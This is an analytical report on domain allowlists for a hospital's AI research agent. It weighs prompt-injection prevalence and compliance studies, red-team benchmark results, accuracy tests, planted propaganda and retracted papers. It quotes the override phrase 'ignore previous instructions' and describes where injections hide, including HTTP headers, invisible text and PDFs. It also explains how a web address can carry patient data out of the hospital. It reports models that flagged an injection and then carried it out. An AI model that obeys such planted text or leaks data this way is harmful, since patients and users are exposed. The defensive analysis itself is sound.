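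The hospital could approve individual documents instead, but Nieman Lab points out that evaluating each article would be expensive and would delay the use of new material. A database that records each item's publication type makes this cheaper. Software can use that record to admit randomised trials and leave out preprints, although the publication type doesn't show whether a trial is good.

### Keeping the list current

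A document can be discredited while its publisher remains trusted. When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper online with a notice, and the journal's domain stays on the allowlist. Copies elsewhere may not carry the notice, and retracted papers do turn up in AI answers. To catch them, the hospital would have to check each paper against a retraction database when the agent retrieves it.

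A change of ownership can affect the whole site. The marketing company Red Ventures bought CNET in 2020, and Wikipedia's editors later concluded that its editorial standards had declined from then on. They downgraded it only in February 2023, after news that CNET was publishing AI-generated articles with many factual errors. An allowlist that relied on CNET's old reputation would have admitted those articles. NewsGuard's data include each site's ownership, which could alert whoever maintains a list to a sale before the quality of the articles changes.

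A domain can also change hands when its owner stops paying for it. Anyone can then register the name, and the new owner's site will still be on the allowlist. Dead entries are common in large lists. Yang and Menczer found some inactive sites among the 11,520 domains that Lin and colleagues had compiled, and kept only the 7,523 that also appeared in Tranco's ranking. Some of the sites they dropped may have been active but had too little traffic to rank.

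Removing a source late can create a lot of work. In February 2026, English Wikipedia blacklisted archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, after it had altered some of them. Editors then had to start removing 695,000 links to the site.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues cite research suggesting that a news outlet's accuracy and political bias are unlikely to shift over time, which they used to justify combining ratings from different years. The owner of a list may therefore gain more from watching for sales, expired registrations and retractions than from reviewing every entry each month. A fixed collection also needs attention, since the experts marked some of the Icelandic service's own articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013, as outdated.

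### Who decides

Whoever maintains the list controls what users can learn from the agent. Einarsson and colleagues accept that an approved list would make a public service more reliable, but they object that it concentrates editorial power. That is awkward for a public body, especially when its service answers questions about a coming referendum, as the Icelandic one did. As alternatives, they discuss having experts independent of the service label sources for readers, or letting users choose which domains the agent may search. They write that few mainstream systems offer users that choice, although ChatGPT's deep research feature does.

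When users choose the sources, a patient may not know which medical sites are sound, and a voter may pick only outlets that share the voter's politics. The hospital also has a duty of care that a general search service doesn't have, so it has a better claim to decide for its users. An institution can combine the two approaches by setting an outer limit and letting users narrow it, as Anthropic's search filter allows.

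Wikipedia's decisions about sources are still disputed, even though editors discuss them in public and archive every discussion. American conservatives accuse the editors of bias because several deprecated outlets supported Donald Trump. Other critics say it is unclear who the volunteer editors are or how anyone vets them. Defenders reply that the editors weigh their decisions carefully and consider accuracy.

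Data can't easily settle this, because the available measures of accuracy come from raters who face similar objections. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news brands, describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Nieman Lab reports a proposal to give sites credit for having politically diverse audiences, which would rely less on reviewers' opinions, but the research behind it used NewsGuard's ratings as its measure of quality.

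Small languages lose more from rating-based lists because raters have examined fewer of their sources. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found MBFC ratings for all 27 American outlets on their shortlist, but for only 20 of the 40 German ones. An allowlist built on those ratings would refuse the other 20 German outlets only because MBFC hasn't rated them. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers, compared with tens of millions for German, so losing a few Icelandic outlets could leave an agent with nothing to read on some questions.

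But local control doesn't guarantee better choices. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022, the European Union's disinformation unit found that several other language editions were citing pro-Russian sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted.

An allowlist can also exclude minority views, because the people who hold them often publish on blogs and advocacy sites that fail tests of editorial control. Einarsson and colleagues regard such outlets as a legitimate part of democratic debate, but not as vetted sources of fact. Wikipedia similarly lets editors cite a deprecated source for uncontroversial statements about itself. A domain allowlist can't make that exception, so it either admits a campaign group's site for every purpose or leaves the agent to rely on other people's accounts of the group's position.

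## How far a list reduces exposure to injected instructions

Suppose the hospital has finished its list and a proxy now enforces it. Its agent will read fewer hostile pages than before. How much harm this prevents depends on three factors, which multiply:

expected harm = exposure × compliance × damage

An allowlist mainly reduces exposure, the chance that the agent reads an injected instruction during a task. Software that detects injections and better training reduce compliance, the chance that the model obeys an injected instruction it has read. Narrower permissions reduce damage, the harm the agent can then do with its tools and the data it can reach.

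If one factor is already close to zero, reducing the others barely lowers the risk. An agent that summarises public articles for a doctor who checks every source can't do much damage, so a strict list adds little security. The same list adds far more security for an agent that can open patient records and send email.

The factors also affect one another. Someone who gets an instruction onto a medical journal's website has probably worded it more carefully than someone who puts one on a personal blog as a joke. A list removes the joke instructions first, so the model may be more likely to follow the injections that remain than the ones removed.

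### How common injections are on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches by hand, in groups where many were alike. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. (A host is the full name at the start of a web address, such as `docs.python.org`.)

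This works out at about 8 affected pages per million. If an agent read 100 pages at random, its chance of reading at least one affected page would be 1 − (1 − 0.000008)^100, or about 0.08%, which is roughly one research task in 1,240. The true figure is higher because the search could only find phrases the researchers had thought of. But even if they missed nine affected pages out of ten, the chance would be under 1%.

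They also sorted the injections by who had written them.

| Who wrote the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content such as job postings | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and forum posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Site operators account for four-fifths of the injections because an operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages at once. Outsiders' text makes up a larger share when counted by host, accounting for 106 of the 285 hosts, or 37%. An allowlist can exclude a site whose operator writes injections, but it does much less about injections that someone else wrote on a respectable site.

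More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends before a page and that a browser doesn't display. These injections reach the model only if the agent's software passes the headers on, which means many agents' models would never receive them.

Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. A list of well-known sites would therefore keep out many of the injections in the study. Rates also varied by subject. Job listings, shopping and web hosting had raised rates even among some of the more popular domains, while banking and air travel had comparatively low ones. An agent that searches the open web may encounter more injections than these figures suggest, because the AI search tools that Zhang and colleagues compared favoured less popular domains.

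Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and sorted the whole collection by purpose. Of the 15,387 injections, 8,469 tried to make the model produce rubbish, such as a string of random numbers. Another 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. (Some injections had more than one purpose.)

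About 87% of the injections in the study were invisible to a human visitor because they were in headers, comments in the page's code, or text the same colour as its background. Someone who vets the hospital's sites by reading them in a browser will therefore miss most injections. Searching the page source would work better, and the search doesn't have to be quick, because injections tend to last. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

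### How often models obey ordinary injections

To estimate compliance, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 trials.

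The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. They did so most often when the page was in plain text, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code around an instruction gives the model clues that someone has hidden it, and that converting the page to plain text removes those clues. The raw response had the lowest rate, 0.2%, partly because raw pages were so long that about a quarter of those trials ended in an error.

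Small models followed injected instructions most often, at 8.0% of those in plain text. Two commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed 0.6% of injections across all four forms and pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials. In six trials, however, a model warned about the instruction and then carried it out.

Together, the two estimates imply that an agent reading 100 random pages for a task has about a 0.08% × 1.6% chance, or one in 80,000, of encountering an injection and obeying it. The most likely result would then be a useless answer. If this were the only risk, few organisations would give up most of the web to prevent it.

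The trials did not, however, test whether an agent with tools would act on the instruction, because the models only wrote summaries. The sample also gave each distinct injection equal weight, regardless of how many pages carried it. And a site can show an injection only to AI agents while serving a harmless page to everyone else, so Common Crawl's copies would not contain those injections.

### What Google and Palo Alto Networks found

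Two security teams also reported in 2026 on injections they had found in the wild. Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl for suspicious phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and pages designed to keep AI agents away, including one designed to lure them to another page that streams text endlessly. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

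Malicious injections nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated. Its scan left out most social media, where people have also found injections. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attacks in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

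Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security company's research team, found more hostile examples in the data that its products collect. One page advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and fake comments, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use. Another page told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. About 14% of the injections in the team's data aimed to destroy data, whereas only 1% of those that Khodayari and colleagues collected contained destructive commands or similar code. This may be because a security company sees more hostile sites than a general archive does.

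Almost none of the sites in the team's twelve case studies would be on a hospital's list. They include a spa's site, several personal sites and an imitation of a betting company's site. But two of the case-study sites had addresses ending in `pages.dev`, a domain under which a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain. If a filter applies each entry to all its subdomains, listing `pages.dev` to reach one useful project would also admit both of those sites and every other customer's.

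Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither report estimates how common injections are. The reports are more useful as evidence of what attackers have tried so far, and most of those attempts were crude.

### When the attacker chooses the page

The estimate of 8 pages per million covers pages that nobody aimed at a particular agent. An attacker who wants the hospital's records could target its agent by registering a domain, hiding instructions in a detailed article on dosing an uncommon drug, and pushing the article up the search rankings. One more page barely changes the average across the web. But if a clinician asks about that drug, the agent might have a 50% chance of opening the article, compared with the 0.08% exposure estimated for a task without a targeted attack.

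An allowlist reduces that 50% to zero, however skilfully the attacker has written the page, because nobody has listed the new domain.

The attacker can then put the same text on a site the hospital does list, so the length of the list matters less than who can write on the listed sites. A list of 500 journals that don't allow reader comments might expose the agent to less risk than a list of five sites that includes a public forum.

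### What outsiders can write on trusted sites

Besides comments and advertisements, a trusted page may carry snippets of text from other websites, as Eric Lawrence points out in his post on text/plain. A journal's editors may never have read the snippets on its pages.

Job boards and online shops consist largely of text from outsiders. Khodayari and colleagues found 25 such hosts with an average of 82 affected pages each, often from many unconnected contributors. One job advertisement told AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT", presumably so that the employer could reject automated applicants. A scammer could post a listing containing harmful instructions on the same board. A user who wants an agent to look for jobs can't solve this by removing the job boards from the list.

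Programming agents have a similar problem. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a large public competition in attacking AI agents, and they name code repositories, emails and documents among the outside sources that agents process. An agent that fixes software usually needs to read other people's code, instructions and bug reports. Putting `github.com` on the allowlist lets the agent read strangers' repositories as well as the official ones.

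A sentence injected into an editable reference work such as Wikipedia stays there until somebody removes it. Editors may remove it quickly from a busy article, but an attacker who knows roughly when an agent will read the page needs it to stay up only briefly. A cached index that copied the article before the removal would keep supplying the injection until its next update.

Research manuscripts can contain injections too. In 2025, papers on the preprint server arXiv were found to contain hidden instructions meant to get a favourable report from any reviewer who gave the paper to a language model. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 mentions review manipulation in academic papers as a low-impact form of injection known before its own findings, but such instructions could also mislead a research agent. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually discards colour and font size, so a sentence too pale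 or too small for a person to notice reaches the model as ordinary text. An agent comparing ten studies might then rate one of them too highly. arXiv would be an obvious entry on many research lists, and its moderators can't be expected to find every such sentence.

Sometimes the trusted publisher writes the instruction. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,051 injections that asserted copyright, on relatively few hosts, which suggests that larger publishers were responsible for many of them. One common template states that the model does not have permission to use the content. If a listed publisher adds this to its articles, the hospital's agent may refuse to summarise a paper that the hospital has paid for. Google also found site owners who asked AI systems to include extra context in their summaries, which it considers benign. The report from Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 opens with a notice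 that AI agents should treat its examples as educational and not follow them. A security team could reasonably list that site, and its agent would then read both the notice and a dozen descriptions of hostile instructions.

A list of web domains also has no effect on instructions that arrive by other routes. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for any of their owners to ask an agent for a summary.

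### Current attack success rates

Results on the crude injections found on ordinary web pages are a poor guide to how a model handles a skilled attacker. The most detailed figures on skilled attacks come from the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. It includes a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and tried them in 37 scenarios, such as making an agent leak private data or move money. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. That 15-attempt chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

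The comparison between companies is inexact because Anthropic's models ran with filters that pass some sensitive requests to an older Claude model, and the other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

Anthropic also tested browser agents in 110 prepared environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded with Anthropic's strongest protection, which checks both incoming text and outgoing actions. Statistically, though, up to about 3% of similar environments could still be vulnerable, because the test covered only 110. The testers had also developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1.

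The results for coding agents were much worse. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had practised on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, and it got 200 attempts at each. Its newest version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. Software that checks incoming text for injections cut this to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test highly favourable to the attacker, since a real one can't usually rehearse against the target and risks detection with each attempt. Without the checking software, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. All the successful attacks came through the older model that answers when a filter intervenes, but they would still have affected users.

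How much a list helps depends heavily on these rates. In the table's invented example, an attacker puts 1,000 hostile pages in an agent's path, and a list would block 900 of them. The compliance rates are Anthropic's for Fable 5.1, with each page counted as one attempt.

| Test that supplies the compliance rate | Compliance | Successful attacks without a list | Successful attacks with a list | Attacks the list prevents |
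|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, single attempt | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Browser agent, no safeguards | 2.64% | 26 | 3 | 24 |
| Coding agent, newest Shade, with checking software | 12.80% | 128 | 13 | 115 |
| Coding agent, newest Shade, without it | 56.87% | 569 | 57 | 512 |

The list prevents 90% of successful attacks in every row, which is less than one attack in the first row and more than 500 in the last. But it blocks the same number of good pages in every row. The case for a strict list as a defence against injection therefore gets weaker as models become harder to fool, unless a single successful attack would be disastrous.

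The last two rows probably overstate the list's benefit. A coding agent needs sites where strangers publish code, so a usable list would block far fewer than 900 of the 1,000 pages. Anthropic's tests found the highest compliance in coding, which is also where an allowlist can reduce exposure least.

Models have quickly become better at resisting injected instructions. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker facing Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the September card's test of the same kind of task, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The test scenarios may have changed, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

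Low attack success rates can also rise again when the attacks change. In July, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, the same model's rate was 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. A change in the filters active during the test may explain part of the increase. Still, the hospital should be wary of relying on a rate measured against older attacks. This is the best remaining argument for a list, because a new kind of attack can suddenly make a model more likely to follow injected instructions, but it doesn't give the attacker a way to put them on a listed site.

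Less test data has been published for other models. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered tests on four kinds of agent, OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since released more results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks came through the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they reach a web agent. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

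A hospital that uses a well-defended commercial browser agent might therefore accept a fairly long list and check mainly whether outsiders can add text to the sites. A hospital that runs a small open-weight model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient data in the building, has more reason to be strict. In trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models of that size followed 8% of the plain-text injections, most of which were pranks and protests by people who weren't trying very hard.

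## How restricted sources change the accuracy of answers

The hospital also wants its list to make the agent's answers more accurate, even when nobody is attacking the agent. Searching the open web for a drug or symptom returns health blogs and news stories alongside the guideline a specialist would use, and a model may draw on any of them. Researchers can measure the effect of a list by asking a model the same questions with and without it and having experts grade the answers.

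### A test on neurology questions

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested how restricting sources affects accuracy, using 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), a professional society. Half asked for facts, and half described a patient and asked what to do. Three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, answered the questions with the open web and again with searches limited to aan.com and neurology.org, which hosts the society's journals. The researchers also tested OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only its own index of biomedical literature.

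Each system answered every question four times in each condition, which produced 3,640 answers. Two neurologists graded each one as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements.

| Perplexity model | Correct on the open web | Correct with two domains | Reduction in inaccurate and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (the basic model) | 60% | 78% | 45% |
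| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% | 39% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% | 42% |

OpenEvidence answered 82% of questions correctly. Restricting the three Perplexity models to the allowlist required changing only one setting and improved the accuracy of all three. With the allowlist, the basic model did almost as well as Sonar-Pro did on the open web.

With the allowlist, Sonar's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points and the stronger models' by only 8, but the stronger models had less room to improve. Every model gave about two-fifths fewer imperfect answers (last column). If that proportion held for a newer model that already got 95% right, the list would add about two correct answers per hundred. Three models from March 2025 are weak evidence for that forecast, but they suggest that the benefit shrinks as models improve.

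### Which answers improved

The graders called answers "wrong" if they were incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful, and "inaccurate" if they were partly incomplete or had smaller errors. On the open web, 12% of Sonar's answers were wrong, and the list cut that share by about a third. The list barely changed the share of wrong answers from the two stronger models. Nearly all their improvement came from inaccurate answers becoming correct. A hospital that adds a list to a good model should therefore expect more complete answers, but perhaps not fewer dangerous ones.

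Some of the remaining errors probably come from how the models apply what they read. All three did better on factual questions than on patient cases, where they had to combine several recommendations. In an earlier test by the same group, GPT-4o worked directly from the relevant guidelines and still scored slightly lower than the two stronger Perplexity models did with the allowlist.

Masanneck and colleagues also checked whether the sources an answer cited predicted its grade. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher grade if they cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a general health site. Halving the odds would lower a 60% chance of being correct to about 43%. Sonar's answers had twice the odds of a higher grade if they cited the AAN or its journals. Only the AAN citations made a significant difference for Sonar-Pro, and neither kind of citation did for the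 reasoning model.

An allowlist can help by keeping bad pages out and by making the right page easier to find. The basic model seems to have needed both. Sonar-Pro seems to have answered well despite poor sources, as long as it also found the guideline. The reasoning model's result is harder to explain, because its score rose by 8 points even though the type of source no longer predicted its grades. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect of source type, or a count of cited sources may miss some of what the model took from its searches.

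### When the list is known to contain the answer

The questions came from AAN guidelines and the permitted domains were the AAN's own, so the researchers knew in advance that the list covered the subject of every question. A hospital doesn't know this about future questions, and the study can't show what happens when the list lacks the answer.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

accuracy with a list = coverage × accuracy on covered questions + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on the rest

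Coverage is the share of questions that the permitted sources can answer. Suppose that Sonar-Pro, when restricted to the list, gets 88% of covered questions right and none of the rest, while on the open web it gets 80% of all questions right. The list then has to cover 91% of questions to match the open web's accuracy. If the model could answer 40% of the uncovered questions from memory, the required coverage would fall to 83%. Sonar, which is less accurate on the open web, needs only 77% coverage even with no help from memory. A weaker model can therefore benefit from a list whose gaps would make a stronger model less accurate.

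Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the overlap between questions and domains and suggest repeating the test with European neurology guidelines on the list. They don't think the overlap explains the whole result, because many questions were paraphrased, no model came close to 100%, and OpenEvidence performed comparably while using a much broader index.

OpenEvidence's index contains only biomedical literature, yet it scored 82%, close to the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web. The higher scores came from a list of two domains chosen to match the questions, which suggests that pointing the model to the right publisher helped more than removing unprofessional ones. But OpenEvidence doesn't disclose its technical design, so its lower score could also come from the model it uses.

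Models also rated political claims more accurately when given curated material. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on rating claims using the six-point scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The models were scored with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. Without search, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. With summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best reached 0.90.

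Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and adding the database raised it by another 0.16. The Gemini models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page. Search can therefore work very differently in different products, and an agent whose search works badly has more to gain from a good collection of sources.

This database had the same advantage as the neurology list, but to a greater degree. It held an article on every claim, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six results 98% of the time. The models mostly had to find the verdict and copy it. Those with web search could still search the web when they received the summaries. DeVerna and colleagues therefore showed the value of adding a good source, which an organisation can do without blocking any others.

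### False claims planted for AI systems

In both of those tests, the open web was unreliable by accident, but some publishers also put false claims online in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried this with a page on a personal website that named Germain as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the work took 20 minutes, and that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim but Anthropic's Claude did not.

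An allowlist would have stopped this, because no sensible list includes a stranger's personal site. Germain also picked a subject that nobody else had written about. Researchers call a subject like this a data void, meaning that reliable sources have published little or nothing on it. Whoever writes about it first supplies most of the search results.

The largest known effort of this kind is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, though one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concludes that the intended readers are AI systems. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network,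 and 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the claim.

Other researchers dispute that figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an April 2025 test of four chatbots. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network. Only four answers linked to the network to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories.

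Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it added a warning. The later study used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five obscure claims and three claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. NewsGuard's figure is closer to the result of a stress test, and the later study's lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would see, although neither study sampled real questions.

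Results in more recent tests also vary with the questions. In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, without any prompts from a malign actor. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results did worse. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on 50 claims from a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions and collected 3,000 answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source.

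The highest rates of contested or false claims come from questions chosen because reliable coverage is missing. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. Both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those cases and Claude in 28%. When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral answered that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

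GDI then gave Claude a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But a similar number of answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions, 10 of 34 in one and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but removing the known bad sites didn't solve the problem. NewsGuard had predicted this for the Pravda network, which keeps adding domains and mostly copies stories available elsewhere.

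An allowlist would have removed the copies on unknown sites too. The agent would then have found little or nothing about Volnoye, and the accuracy of its answer would have depended on how the model handles an empty search. The allowlist prevents the false answer if the model reports that it found no evidence. But if the model answers as though the question's premise were true, the user gets the same false answer with no source to check.

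Propagandists can also try to place material on allowlisted sites. Demos describes how they put false material on sites that look credible so that a chatbot's search will treat it as reliable. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries, but also warned that the network exploits platforms such as Wikipedia, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

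### Retracted papers and other errors inside the list

An allowlist of scientific sources blocks nearly all of this propaganda, but it still admits flawed research. The best-measured examples are retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of fraud or serious error.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI tools on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. Three of the tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, are built for searching research literature, so they resemble an agent with a strict allowlist. Their topic overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 40 to 53% of cases, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. None of the three handled all five questions correctly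 for any paper, while ChatGPT 5 did so for eight.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because two general tools, Claude and Perplexity, also included 40% of the retracted papers without a warning. With only 15 papers, a difference of three could be due to chance. OpenEvidence, which the researchers analysed separately because it covers only health care, did well in topic overviews but poorly when asked to identify retracted articles. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that restricting a tool to scientific literature makes it better at avoiding bad science. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on fixed databases that their makers rarely update, so a paper can stay there unchanged after it is retracted.

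Models can't reliably identify retracted papers from memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. In over 80% of cases, the models said the paper had not been retracted. They very rarely made the opposite mistake, with 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound papers. A model's claim that a paper has been retracted is therefore worth taking seriously, but the absence of such a claim is almost no evidence that the paper is sound.

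Web access helps, but not reliably. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote a question about the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about 60% of those. Grok 3 used them in 69 and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half. The missing warnings are more worrying than the number of uses, which is weak evidence about ordinary research because the questions were designed to lead to the retracted papers.

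Copies of retracted papers that lack the retraction notice are part of the problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimated that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so an agent that could search only this collection could not find out about it. OpenAlex, an open index of research, correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in another sample from the same study. Checking each paper against such an index when the agent retrieves it would therefore catch most retracted papers, provided that the hospital's list lets the agent reach the index.

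How often a system cites retracted work without a warning depends on the subject. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed might do so in only about 0.2% of its supporting citations. At that rate, about 4% of reports with 20 citations would contain at least one such citation. But retractions cluster around disputed and fraud-prone questions, where the rate would be much higher and where a clinician is more likely to want help.

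The neurology study classed every peer-reviewed journal as a professional source. A filter that used the same rule without checking whether journals actually review their papers would also admit predatory journals, which only pretend to. A list of named journals avoids this if whoever compiles it knows the field.

Outdated official guidance can mislead an agent. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that corrected errors in EU law and internet standards persist in training data. In both fields, a superseded text may look just as authoritative as its replacement.

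### When every source comes from one publisher

The neurologists in the study by Masanneck and colleagues graded answers by whether they agreed with AAN guidelines. This standard is reasonable, but it could not detect errors in the guidelines themselves. Suppose a new trial in another journal shows that a recommended drug does more harm than good. An agent on the open web might report the trial and lose marks, while one limited to the AAN's domains would repeat the old recommendation and be marked correct.

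Independent sources protect against this because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If two publishers are each wrong about 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. When only one is wrong, the agent will usually see that they disagree. Two pages from the same society often rest on the same guideline. If the guideline is wrong, both pages are wrong, and the agent may take their agreement as confirmation. Restricting an agent to one publisher can therefore make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In the neurology test, the grades for repeated answers to the same question varied less with the list than without it, but this would also happen if the agent kept repeating one source's mistake.

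Some of the best answers in the propaganda tests depended on comparing sources. Claude could warn users about Volnoye because it had searched for confirmation from Ukrainian officials and independent monitors and found none. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media, which it could do only by seeing who was making the claim. An allowlist that removes state media keeps a weaker model from treating its claims as true, but it also stops a stronger model from explaining where a rumour started.

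Sometimes the correction to a false claim is on a site that few allowlists would include. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found the article and summarised it in English. A hospital in Germany or the United States probably wouldn't have that Turkish site on its list. It could more easily add a second neurology society from another continent, which would at least let its agent detect when the two societies recommend different treatments.

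## Why reputable destinations can still leak data

Adding a second neurology society to the hospital's list may improve the agent's answers, but it also gives the agent another place to send data. Limiting where the agent can send requests, which security engineers call egress control, reduces the damage if the model follows an injected instruction.

### How a web address carries data

Suppose the agent looks up a drug at `https://journal.example/search?term=warfarin`. The domain, `journal.example`, determines where the request goes, and the site reads the rest of the address to search for "warfarin". Encryption hides that part from others on the network but not from the site, so if the agent adds a patient's name there, the site's owner receives it, even if no page exists at that address.

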